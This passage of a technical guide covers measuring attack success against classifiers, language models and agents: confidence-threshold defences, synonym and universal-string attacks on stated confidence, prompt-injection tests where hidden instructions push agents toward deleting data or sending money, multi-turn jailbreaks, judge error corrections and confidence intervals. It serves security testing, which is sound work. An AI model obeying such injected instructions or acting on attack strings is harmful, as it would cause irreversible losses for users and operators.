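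A classifier can lower this error by refusing more, so the figure means little unless the report also states how many correct answers the classifier refuses. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold on separate, unaltered images so that it refuses at most 1% of correct answers. The marketplace's 5.0% would break this rule. The marketplace would need a lower threshold to keep to 9 refusals out of 900, and that would let more attacks through. Stutz and colleagues also tried limits of 2% and 5%, but these improved their results only slightly.

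### Training a classifier to be unsure under attack

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to label altered images correctly with high confidence. Stutz and colleagues suspected that this was why the protection often fails when an alteration slightly exceeds the budget used in training. They trained the network to become less confident as the alteration grows, so that altered images could be rejected when confidence fell below a threshold.

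For each altered training image, the target score for the correct label is:

target = λ + (1 − λ) / K, where λ = (1 − size of change / ε)¹⁰

K is the number of labels and ε is the training budget. With ten labels, the correct label's target is 1 for an unaltered image, 0.41 for a change of a tenth of the budget, and 0.10 for a change of half the budget or more. The other labels share the rest equally, so at half the budget all ten targets are about the same. Half of the images in each training batch stay unaltered, which trains the network to remain confident on ordinary inputs.

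Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers with small L-infinity changes, then also tested them with larger changes and other norms. The table shows robust error on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. All the classifiers could refuse to answer under the 1% rule.

| Test images and budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
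| SVHN, L-infinity 0.03 (used in training) | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, L-infinity 0.06 | 100.0% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, L2 2 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.03 (used in training) | 100.0% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.06 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

The new method helped most against L2 changes, which neither network had seen in training. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly worse than adversarial training at the training budget and almost useless at twice that budget. TRADES, another kind of adversarial training, did much better at the training budget, with an error of 43.5%, but it used a far larger network.

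Confidence-calibrated training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images less than adversarial training did. On CIFAR-10, its error without refusals was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training. With refusals, its error fell to 6.7%, lower than the ordinary network's 7.4%.

This still doesn't solve the problem for an operator. Even at the training budget, attackers could get a confident wrong answer on more than a third of the house numbers that passed the threshold and on about two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images.

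### Attackers who aim for high confidence

The column for ordinary training shows that a confidence threshold does little by itself. An ordinary network could reject its least confident answers, but the robust error was still at least 99.9% in all six rows because the attacks were designed to produce confident mistakes.

Standard attacks don't always do that. Projected gradient descent usually raises the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the correct label's score. Suppose the search can reach one of two results:

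| | Correct label | Wrong label A | Wrong label B | Loss | Passes a threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 3.91 | No |
| Result 2 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 2.53 | Yes |

The standard search selects the first result because its loss is higher, but the marketplace would refuse that answer. An attacker who knows about the threshold would choose the second result. Stutz and colleagues therefore changed the attack to raise the highest score among the wrong labels.

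The marketplace's 45.6% came from attacks that ignored the threshold. Suppose the tester repeats the test with attacks that aim for high confidence within the same budget, and they produce wrong answers with confidence above 0.90 on 600 of the 900 photographs. The threshold then lowers the attack success rate by only 3.3 points, to 66.7%, instead of by 24.4 points. The marketplace would still refuse 5.0% of correct answers.

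Hiding the scores from sellers would slow such an attack but not prevent it. A seller can usually tell whether the marketplace accepted a photograph at once or held it for review. A decision-based attack can treat a held photograph as a failure and keep searching until it finds one that the model mislabels and the marketplace accepts without review.

Finding confident mistakes can take many attempts. On SVHN, Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks against their classifier, with 84 restarts in total. The best single run gave a robust error of 23.6%, and the next best gave 13.7%. When they kept the most confident wrong answer from any run for each image, the error rose to 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the best single run gave 52.1%, close to the combined 56.0%.

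Stutz and colleagues take this as a sign that their classifier is harder to attack. It also makes the 39.1% less certain, because combining the runs added so much that further restarts might add more. A tester who ran only one attack would have reported an error of 23.6% or less.

Some defences replace the softmax score with another signal. Feature squeezing filters the image in several ways and compares the network's outputs, on the assumption that filtering removes the attacker's changes. Capelli and colleagues instead check whether the activity in the network's inner layers is typical of the label the network assigns. Such scores can detect many attacks that weren't designed to evade them, but attackers can also target the scores. Capelli and colleagues note that attackers can design inputs to get past the filters. In Stutz and colleagues' tests on SVHN, two detectors that use a network's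 inner layers had robust errors of 73.0% and 91.0%, even though they faced fewer kinds of attack than the other classifiers.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence in language models

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each one. A tester with access to these probabilities can turn them into a confidence score. Kim and Kang use the geometric mean of the probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their product is 0.216, and the score is the cube root of that, 0.6.

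The tester can also ask the model how sure it is, and it may answer "80%". Researchers call this stated or verbalised confidence. Testers can use it even when the developer hides the model's probabilities, and it is what users see. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can be well calibrated on one of the two measures and badly calibrated on the other, so a report must state which it used.

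A model's stated confidence reflects more than its token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that, in Google's language model Gemma, internal activity just after an answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence that the token probabilities could not account for. Gemma's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

Language models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found this overconfidence across models, subjects and ways of asking. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced some of it to a small set of components in the middle and later layers of two models. Adjusting those components while the models ran made their stated confidence much better calibrated. High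 stated confidence in a wrong answer is therefore normal even without an attack, so a tester should check the same model on ordinary questions before attributing that confidence to an attack.

Token probabilities have a different problem because they can change with the prompt even when the answer does not. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text in front of each answer, so its correctness stayed the same. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which also asked for a confidence figure.

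In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the prompt determined whether the token score or stated confidence had clearly lower calibration error. The prompt also affected how well the token score separated right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence.

The result matters for attack tests even though nobody was attacking these models. An attack on a language model changes the prompt, and that change alone may move the token score. The tester can check this by rewording the same prompts harmlessly, with about as many changes as the attack makes, and measuring the scores again. This control serves the same purpose as random noise in a test on images.

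### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, looked for small changes to a prompt that lower a model's stated confidence. One of their attacks works like this:

1. Ask the model the question and record its stated confidence.
2. Remove one word at a time and see how much the stated confidence changes.
3. Starting with the words that matter most, replace each with a synonym, and keep the question close to its original meaning.

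Another attack makes random changes by substituting synonyms, swapping neighbouring words or removing words. Both need only the model's replies.

Obadinma and Zhu tested the attacks on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 with medical questions, questions about common misconceptions and questions that need several steps of reasoning. On average, the synonym attack lowered stated confidence by 5.8 points and changed 22.2% of the originally correct answers. The random changes lowered confidence by 7.6 points and changed 42.0% of the originally correct answers. Some of the new answers may be reasonable, since removing or swapping words can alter a question's meaning.

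How far confidence fell depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. When they asked GPT-3.5 to think step by step through the reasoning questions and give one confidence figure at the end, random changes lowered that figure from 95.1% to 91.6%, while 29.5% of the correct answers changed. When they asked it to rate its confidence in each step as well as in the whole answer, the overall figure fell from 85.5% to 66.9%, and 41.1% of the correct answers changed. An operator watching only for a drop in confidence would have missed most of the damage with the first method.

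Obadinma and Zhu also built a reusable attack, a string of words that lowers confidence on many different questions. They started with random strings from a list of about 2,000 words related to uncertainty, then repeatedly kept the strings that lowered confidence most, combined them and replaced some of their words at random. The result goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's question, so an attacker who inserts it once affects every later user. Across all the attacks, average stated confidence fell by up to 30%. Most of the defences they tried had little effect or made matters worse.

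All of these attacks lower the model's confidence. If an operator sends low-confidence answers to employees, the attacks would mainly create extra work or make users distrust correct answers. The results don't measure how easily an attacker could get a model to state high confidence in a particular wrong answer, so an operator who relies on stated confidence to catch fraud needs a separate test for that.

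For either kind of test, the tester should save the exact prompt, the answer and the stated confidence before and during the attack, plus the token probabilities if the developer provides them. The report can then give the share of correct answers that became wrong and, separately, the share that became wrong while the stated confidence stayed above the operator's threshold. If an employee checks every answer with a stated confidence below 80%, a wrong answer at 85% reaches the user and one at 75% does not, although both lower the average confidence by almost the same amount.

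## Counting successful attacks on language models and agents

A successful attack on a classifier changes the label, which a program can detect by comparing two labels. A language model answers in free text and an agent takes actions, so the tester needs to define an attack goal (what the attacker wants to happen), an attempt (one try at that goal), and a judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether the attempt succeeded).

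### Attempts, goals and scenarios

Suppose the marketplace also runs an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. The tester sets up 25 scenarios, each with its own inbox, task and tools, and chooses four attack goals for each one, such as a refund to a stranger's account. Ten attempts at each of the 100 goals make 1,000 attempts. If 60 of them succeed, spread over 12 goals in 5 scenarios, the tester can report three different rates:

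| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 60 / 1,000 | 6% |
| Per goal | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Per scenario | 5 / 25 | 20% |

Any of these rates could appear in a report as "the attack success rate". The rate per attempt estimates an attacker's chance of reaching a randomly chosen goal in a single try (the one-attempt rate), but only if every goal gets the same number of attempts and later attempts don't build on earlier ones. The rate per goal is the ten-attempt rate in this example. The rate per scenario is the share of the agent's tasks that an attacker can successfully attack in at least one way, but each scenario gets 40 attempts, which is partly why this rate is the highest.

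If the marketplace blocks a sender after one suspicious email, the one-attempt rate is closest to what an attacker would achieve. If anyone can keep sending emails, the operator needs a k-attempt rate, with k based on how many emails the marketplace would realistically let through.

### Rates that estimate different things

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. A measured rate estimates an underlying probability. Two rates are comparable only if their underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate measures its own probability accurately.

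Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of this kind in a study of Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for an established one. For their own attack, they generated 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. For the established attack, they generated one response per goal.

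The 0.89 is therefore close to a 392-attempt rate, while the 0.31 is a one-attempt rate. If each response had only a 1% chance of reaching a goal, at least one of 392 would reach it 98% of the time, so the two figures can't show which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established attack 392 attempts as well.

They also measured how often an attacker can succeed through repetition alone. They sent 160 harmful requests, unaltered, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat and generated 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 attack methods on the same model, also with about 50 attempts per goal. The best method scored 0.88, and many others scored below 0.6.

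The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 may not mean much. But the result gives testers a useful control, because they can report the success rate for the unaltered request sent k times alongside any attack's k-attempt rate, much as they would compare an altered photograph with one that has random noise added.

The same success rate can also mean different things depending on which goals researchers test. Some measure an attack on the goals they used to develop it, which usually makes it look more effective, and others use new goals. Researchers also use "Top-1" to mean either the share of goals that at least one attack reaches or the success rate of the single best attack. In the earlier example of three attacks on the marketplace's photographs, these would be 62% and 40%, respectively.

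### How the rate grows with more attempts

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

k-attempt rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2 and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89.3%.

This formula correctly converts a one-attempt rate into the rate for more attempts only if every goal is equally easy to reach. Suppose two agents both have a one-attempt rate of 20% over 100 goals. Attacks on agent A always reach the same 20 goals and never reach the other 80. Against agent B, every attempt has a 20% chance of success, whatever the goal.

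| Attempts per goal | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% |
| 5 | 20% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 20% | 89.3% |

Real systems fall between these extremes. If the attempts are independent and alike, the k-attempt rate is at least the one-attempt rate and at most the formula's result. An attacker who learns from failed attempts can exceed that upper limit.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a model moved from the first pattern towards the second as they made its responses more varied. They used 100 requests and 49 responses per request at each setting. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the 49-attempt rate rose steadily. More variation lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

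Results from AI developers and security companies show how far the formula can be off. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan on a model released in late 2025. The system card for Claude Opus 5, in which its developer Anthropic describes the model's abilities and risks, gives results for newer models from a later Gray Swan test. The table compares the measured rates with those the formula predicts from the one-attempt rate.

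| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time, and for Opus 4.5 the error grows with the number of attempts. Attacks succeed early on the easy goals, so later attempts go mostly to goals that are much harder than average.

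A tester who has saved every result can calculate the k-attempt rate without this assumption. If c of n attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one success is:

rate for one goal = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the ten-attempt rate for that goal is 1 − (10 × 9) / (20 × 19) = 76.3%. The tester then averages these rates over all goals. The method works only if the order of attempts doesn't matter, so it doesn't suit an attacker who adapts after each failure.

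### Goals that would do no harm

A model can fail an attack test by answering a reasonable question. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests designed to break the usage rules of large AI providers. Even without an attack, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall, and with 80% to 94% in some categories.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests did not break the rules under any reasonable reading. One was a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. They compared the ten requests in the politics category with OpenAI's policy and judged that complying with one would clearly violate it and complying with two clearly would not. The other seven were borderline, often because they were phrased as questions about whether the model could do something instead of instructions to do it. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above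 80% in this category for two OpenAI models and treated them as failures to enforce the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

A difference between categories may likewise reflect only the choice of requests, as when the requests about adult content are easy, those about hate speech are hard, and the rate is higher for adult content. Categories are easier to compare when the tester samples the requests from real use, because the rates then measure how often the system misbehaves in practice.

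For each goal, the tester should write down which rule a successful attack would break and exactly what the system would have to do to break it. This is easier for agents than for chatbots. For example, a program can check the records to see whether the marketplace's agent sent a refund to the wrong account.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Where no such record exists, most testers use a language model as the judge, because people are too slow to read thousands of responses. Two rates describe its mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the measured rate is on average:

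observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the judge labels 80 of 1,000 attempts on the marketplace's agent as successes, an observed rate of 8%. If its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.05, the true rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 3.5%. About 35 attacks succeeded, and the judge labeled 32 of them as successes. The other 48 reported successes were failed attacks, so most of the reported successes are false even though the judge labels about 95% of all attempts correctly.

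The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's error rates. The same observed rate of 8% would correspond to a true rate of 6.8% with an FPR of 0.02, and to zero with an FPR of 0.08. If the FPR is higher than the observed rate, the formula gives a negative number, which means that either the two estimated error rates don't apply to this test or the true rate is so low that it is hidden by random variation.

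To estimate the TPR and FPR, people have to label a random sample of responses by hand. If the judge marks only 80 responses as successes, they can check all 80. That removes the false positives but doesn't find the successes the judge missed, so they should also read a random sample of the other 920.

Judge errors do even more damage to comparisons, because the same judge can make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 0.50 and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, the observed rates average 0.46 for the first and 0.60 for the second. An operator would wrongly conclude that the first system is safer.

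Published results suggest that changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. When Andriushchenko and colleagues used a rule-based judge, their attack succeeded on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model from OpenAI as the judge, the figures were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. They also noticed that both kinds of judge often wrongly counted one harmless behavior of Claude 2.1, an older model, as a successful attack, but rarely did so with other models.

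The attack can also affect the judge's accuracy. Some attacks make a model produce nonsense, which judges sometimes count as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

False positives also add up over repeated attempts. Suppose no attack on a system ever works, but the judge has an FPR of 1% and its errors are independent. With 15 attempts per goal, the judge would still report a success on about 14% of the goals (1 − 0.99¹⁵). Anyone publishing a k-attempt rate should therefore check at least one reported success for every goal counted as reached.

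### What developers report

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 come from 28 scenarios in which hidden instructions try to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as deleting data or sending money. The final set has 1,130 attacks from a public competition that Gray Swan ran, chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker reached the goal 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

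Rates for different numbers of attempts can sometimes be compared. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than 15 attempts achieved on Opus 5. More attempts can only raise the rate, so Sol was more vulnerable than Opus 5 in this test. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards that would favour the competitors. Its results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable with the rest, because that model was a target in the competition that produced the attacks.

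The system card also reports three tests in which attackers refined their methods over time. The table shows the results for Opus 5 when it reasons before answering.

| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
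| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25% | 1 |
| Web browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

Almost the same share of attempts succeeded in coding and computer use. But the successes in coding were spread over a third of the scenarios, while the 15 or so successes in computer use all came from one scenario. An operator could look closely at that scenario, but the coding results point to a broader weakness.

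In the browser test, safeguards lowered the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 11 of 129 (8.5%) to none. The 3.7% figure counts attempts, so it should not be compared with 0 of 129 scenarios. The product Anthropic used for this test always runs with at least some safeguards, so the figures without safeguards describe the model, not what a customer would face. The true rate with safeguards may not be zero, since a rate of 1% or 2% could easily produce no successes in 129 scenarios.

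The two kinds of rate can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to the coding test for another of its models, Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. These changes may be due to chance, since there were fewer than 40 successes in 8,000 attempts both with and without the safeguard. Readers given only one of the two figures could not have seen that the result was ambiguous.

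Results from different system cards are hard to combine into a trend. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a browser attack success rate of 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards. It gave the attacker 100 attempts per environment and counted successes as a share of the attacks the model encountered, so runs in which the agent never opened the page with the hidden instructions didn't affect the rate. The newer test uses only environments where the agent always sees the attack, and allows ten attempts per scenario. The fall from 8.0% to 3.7% may reflect a better model, different attacks or both.

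OpenAI's recent figures give the percentage of attacks a model resisted, rather than the percentage that succeeded. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, where the user types the hostile instruction, and 97.13% of indirect prompt injections. GPT-6 Luna, a related model, resisted 95.80% of the indirect injections. The indirect figures deserve some caution because Cross took them from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card.

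Subtracting Sol's indirect score from 100% gives an attack success rate of 2.87%. Opus 5's similar rate of 2.0% is for 15 attempts. If Sol's 2.87% is a one-attempt rate, the limits described earlier put its 15-attempt rate between 2.87% and 35.4%, even before accounting for the differences between the tests.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models that started in late 2026, has the clearest figures for Google's Gemini 4 models. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, had the highest, at 94.3%.

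The order in the tracker differs from the order a reader would get by comparing Google's 2.3% with the 2.0% in Anthropic's system card. Both are 15-attempt rates from Gray Swan, but the scenarios, attacks and Claude versions may have differed. An operator choosing between the two should compare figures from the tracker.

News reports can also omit the number of attempts. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* explains that the tracker's rates refer to 15 different attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same percentages, plus 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but doesn't mention the 15 attacks, so readers could easily mistake the percentages for one-attempt rates.

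According to UA.News, Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. This makes the tracker more independent than a system card, though the company has ties to developers. It created 12 new tests with Nvidia, and Anthropic uses its attack software.

Very low rates can also mean that a test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, leaving little room to improve on them. Anthropic dropped one of its regular tests for the same reason. A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as developers learn to stop them, so an operator should ask when the attacks were made and whether anyone adapted them to the model under test.

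### Single prompts and longer conversations

So far, an attempt has meant one prompt or one hidden instruction, but an attacker can also attack a model over several turns of a conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) measured single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 proprietary models. They used 2,006 single prompts per model and a total of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 longer conversations.

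Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for longer conversations. The two tests ranked the models quite differently:

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
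| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |

With single prompts, Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning looked equally vulnerable. In longer conversations, attacks succeeded 11 times as often on Grok as on Nova 2 Lite. Turning on Grok's reasoning halved its rate, so an operator needs results for the exact settings it will use. Developers have since released newer versions of several of these models, so the figures are more useful as evidence about testing than as a guide to which model to buy.

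The difference column doesn't show the effect of extra turns alone, because Conley and Chang used separate sets of attacks for the two tests. This may be why the Nova models did better in conversations. The multi-turn rate is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and each conversation contained about five attacks. If attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 24.7% of the time, the share of conversations with at least one success could be anywhere from about 25% to 100%.

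Conley and Chang also took the judgments of success from an existing dataset without rechecking them, so they can't rule out judge errors that differ between models. They deliberately included difficult prompts and tested the models without the instructions and filters that a finished product would have, so the rates don't predict how often attacks succeed against real products.

They propose three rules for organisations that release or deploy models:

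- Publish the success rate for each family of multi-turn strategies. Within each of the five families, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart.
- Hold a new version for review if the success rate rises by more than 3 points for any of the three most effective kinds of prompt or the three weakest content areas.
- Review a model by hand if its single-prompt and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

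Eight of the 15 models exceed the 15-point limit. The rule flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, but not Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose fivefold. An operator would do better to set a limit for each rate and treat a large gap as a reason to investigate. The 3-point limit may also cause false alarms. Conley and Chang chose it to exceed the uncertainty in a model's overall rate, but the rate for one kind of prompt is more uncertain because it is based on far fewer prompts.

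Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in how operators read these results. SC Media quotes its conclusion that protection has to move outside the model, to measures such as filters and monitoring, but the study doesn't test whether such products work. Other testing gives some support to Cisco's finding that single prompts can understate the risk. VentureBeat reports that when the testing company Promptfoo attacked GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 4.3% at the start to 78.5% in multi-turn tests.

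For the marketplace's agent, the tester can avoid the counting problem by treating a whole conversation as one attempt. The attempt succeeds if the attacker reaches the goal at any turn, and the tester reports the maximum number of turns. An attacker who may start ten conversations of up to eight turns each then has ten attempts per goal.

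## Stating how uncertain the measured rates are

The marketplace's attack success rate of 70.0% comes from 900 photographs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. A different random draw of uploads might have given 68% or 71%, even with the same attacks and classifier. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. The operator wants to know about all the photographs sellers upload, so the report should give an uncertainty interval beside the rate.

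### The Wilson interval

If p̂ is the rate measured on n independent inputs, its typical distance from the true rate is the standard error:

standard error = √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n)

For 630 successes in 900, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 900) = 0.0153, or about 1.5 percentage points. The simplest 95% interval, often called the normal interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. Here it runs from 67.0% to 73.0%.

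The normal interval goes wrong when a test is small or a rate is close to 0% or 100%. With 0 successes in 20 inputs, the standard error is zero and so is the width of the interval, as if the attack could never work. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

Wilson interval = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible true rate.

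| Successes | Measured rate | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 630 of 900 | 70.0% | 67.0% to 73.0% | 66.9% to 72.9% |
| 70 of 100 | 70.0% | 61.0% to 79.0% | 60.4% to 78.1% |
| 15 of 20 | 75.0% | 56.0% to 94.0% | 53.1% to 88.8% |
| 1 of 20 | 5.0% | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% |

Testing nine times as many inputs makes the interval about a third as wide. The third row could represent the 20 or so medicines in the marketplace's main sample, 15 of which the classifier mislabelled under attack. For the 200 extra medicines, 150 of which were mislabelled, the interval is 68.6% to 80.5%.

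A 95% interval should contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked this by simulating tests with known true rates. The normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which gives similar results.

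*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the normal interval for tests with many questions. The choice hardly matters for the marketplace's 900 photographs, where the normal and Wilson intervals differ by 0.1 points. The Wilson interval is still the safer default because it also works for small tests.

### What zero successes show

In Anthropic's browser test, attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios once the safeguards were on. If the true rate were 1% and the scenarios were independent, a test of this size would still find no successes 27% of the time (0.99¹²⁹). The usual upper bound is the true rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

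upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 129 scenarios, the bound is 2.3%. Each scenario allowed ten attempts, so the bound applies to the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

The "rule of three" shortcut divides 3 by the number of inputs. For 0 of 129, it also gives 2.3%. It works well above about 30 inputs, but with 10 it gives 30% instead of the exact 25.9%. Some software reports 2.8% for 0 of 129 because it calculates a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% risk of error at the upper end. The report should state which kind of bound it uses.

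Ruling out low attack success rates takes many trials. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a tester needs 299 independent trials without a successful attack to rule out a rate of 1% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995 trials, and ruling out 0.01% takes 29,956.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a tester sends 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, and none succeeds. This result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the same test can be nearly useless for rare failures. When comparing a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 with one half as high, even 100,000 clean trials would not double the odds in favor of the lower rate. Kaur concludes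 that operators need other kinds of evidence in such cases.

### Repeated runs and related inputs

Suppose a tester runs 50 scenarios 20 times each and no attack succeeds. If all 1,000 runs are independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.3%. If all the runs of a scenario succeed or fail together, the tester has only 50 independent results, and the bound is 5.8%.

Real tests usually fall between these extremes. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With m runs per scenario, clustering multiplies the variance of the measured rate by the design effect:

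design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 1,000 runs are about as informative as 345 independent ones.

Kaur warns against putting that smaller number into the exact formula. In this example, doing so gives an upper bound of 0.86%, while a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between scenarios, gives 0.55% for the same ρ. When no attack succeeds, the tester can't estimate ρ from the test and has to take it from earlier tests or report the upper bounds at both extremes of ρ, 0.3% and 5.8%.

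If there are some successes, the tester can estimate the interval by resampling whole scenarios:

1. Draw as many scenarios as the test had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the runs of each scenario drawn, and calculate the success rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the rates.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95%.

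In the earlier test of the marketplace's refund agent, 60 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, all in 5 of the 25 scenarios. Treating the attempts as independent gives a Wilson interval of 4.7% to 7.6%. If each of the 5 scenarios had 12 successes, resampling by scenario gives an interval of 1.2% to 10.8%, which is more than three times as wide.

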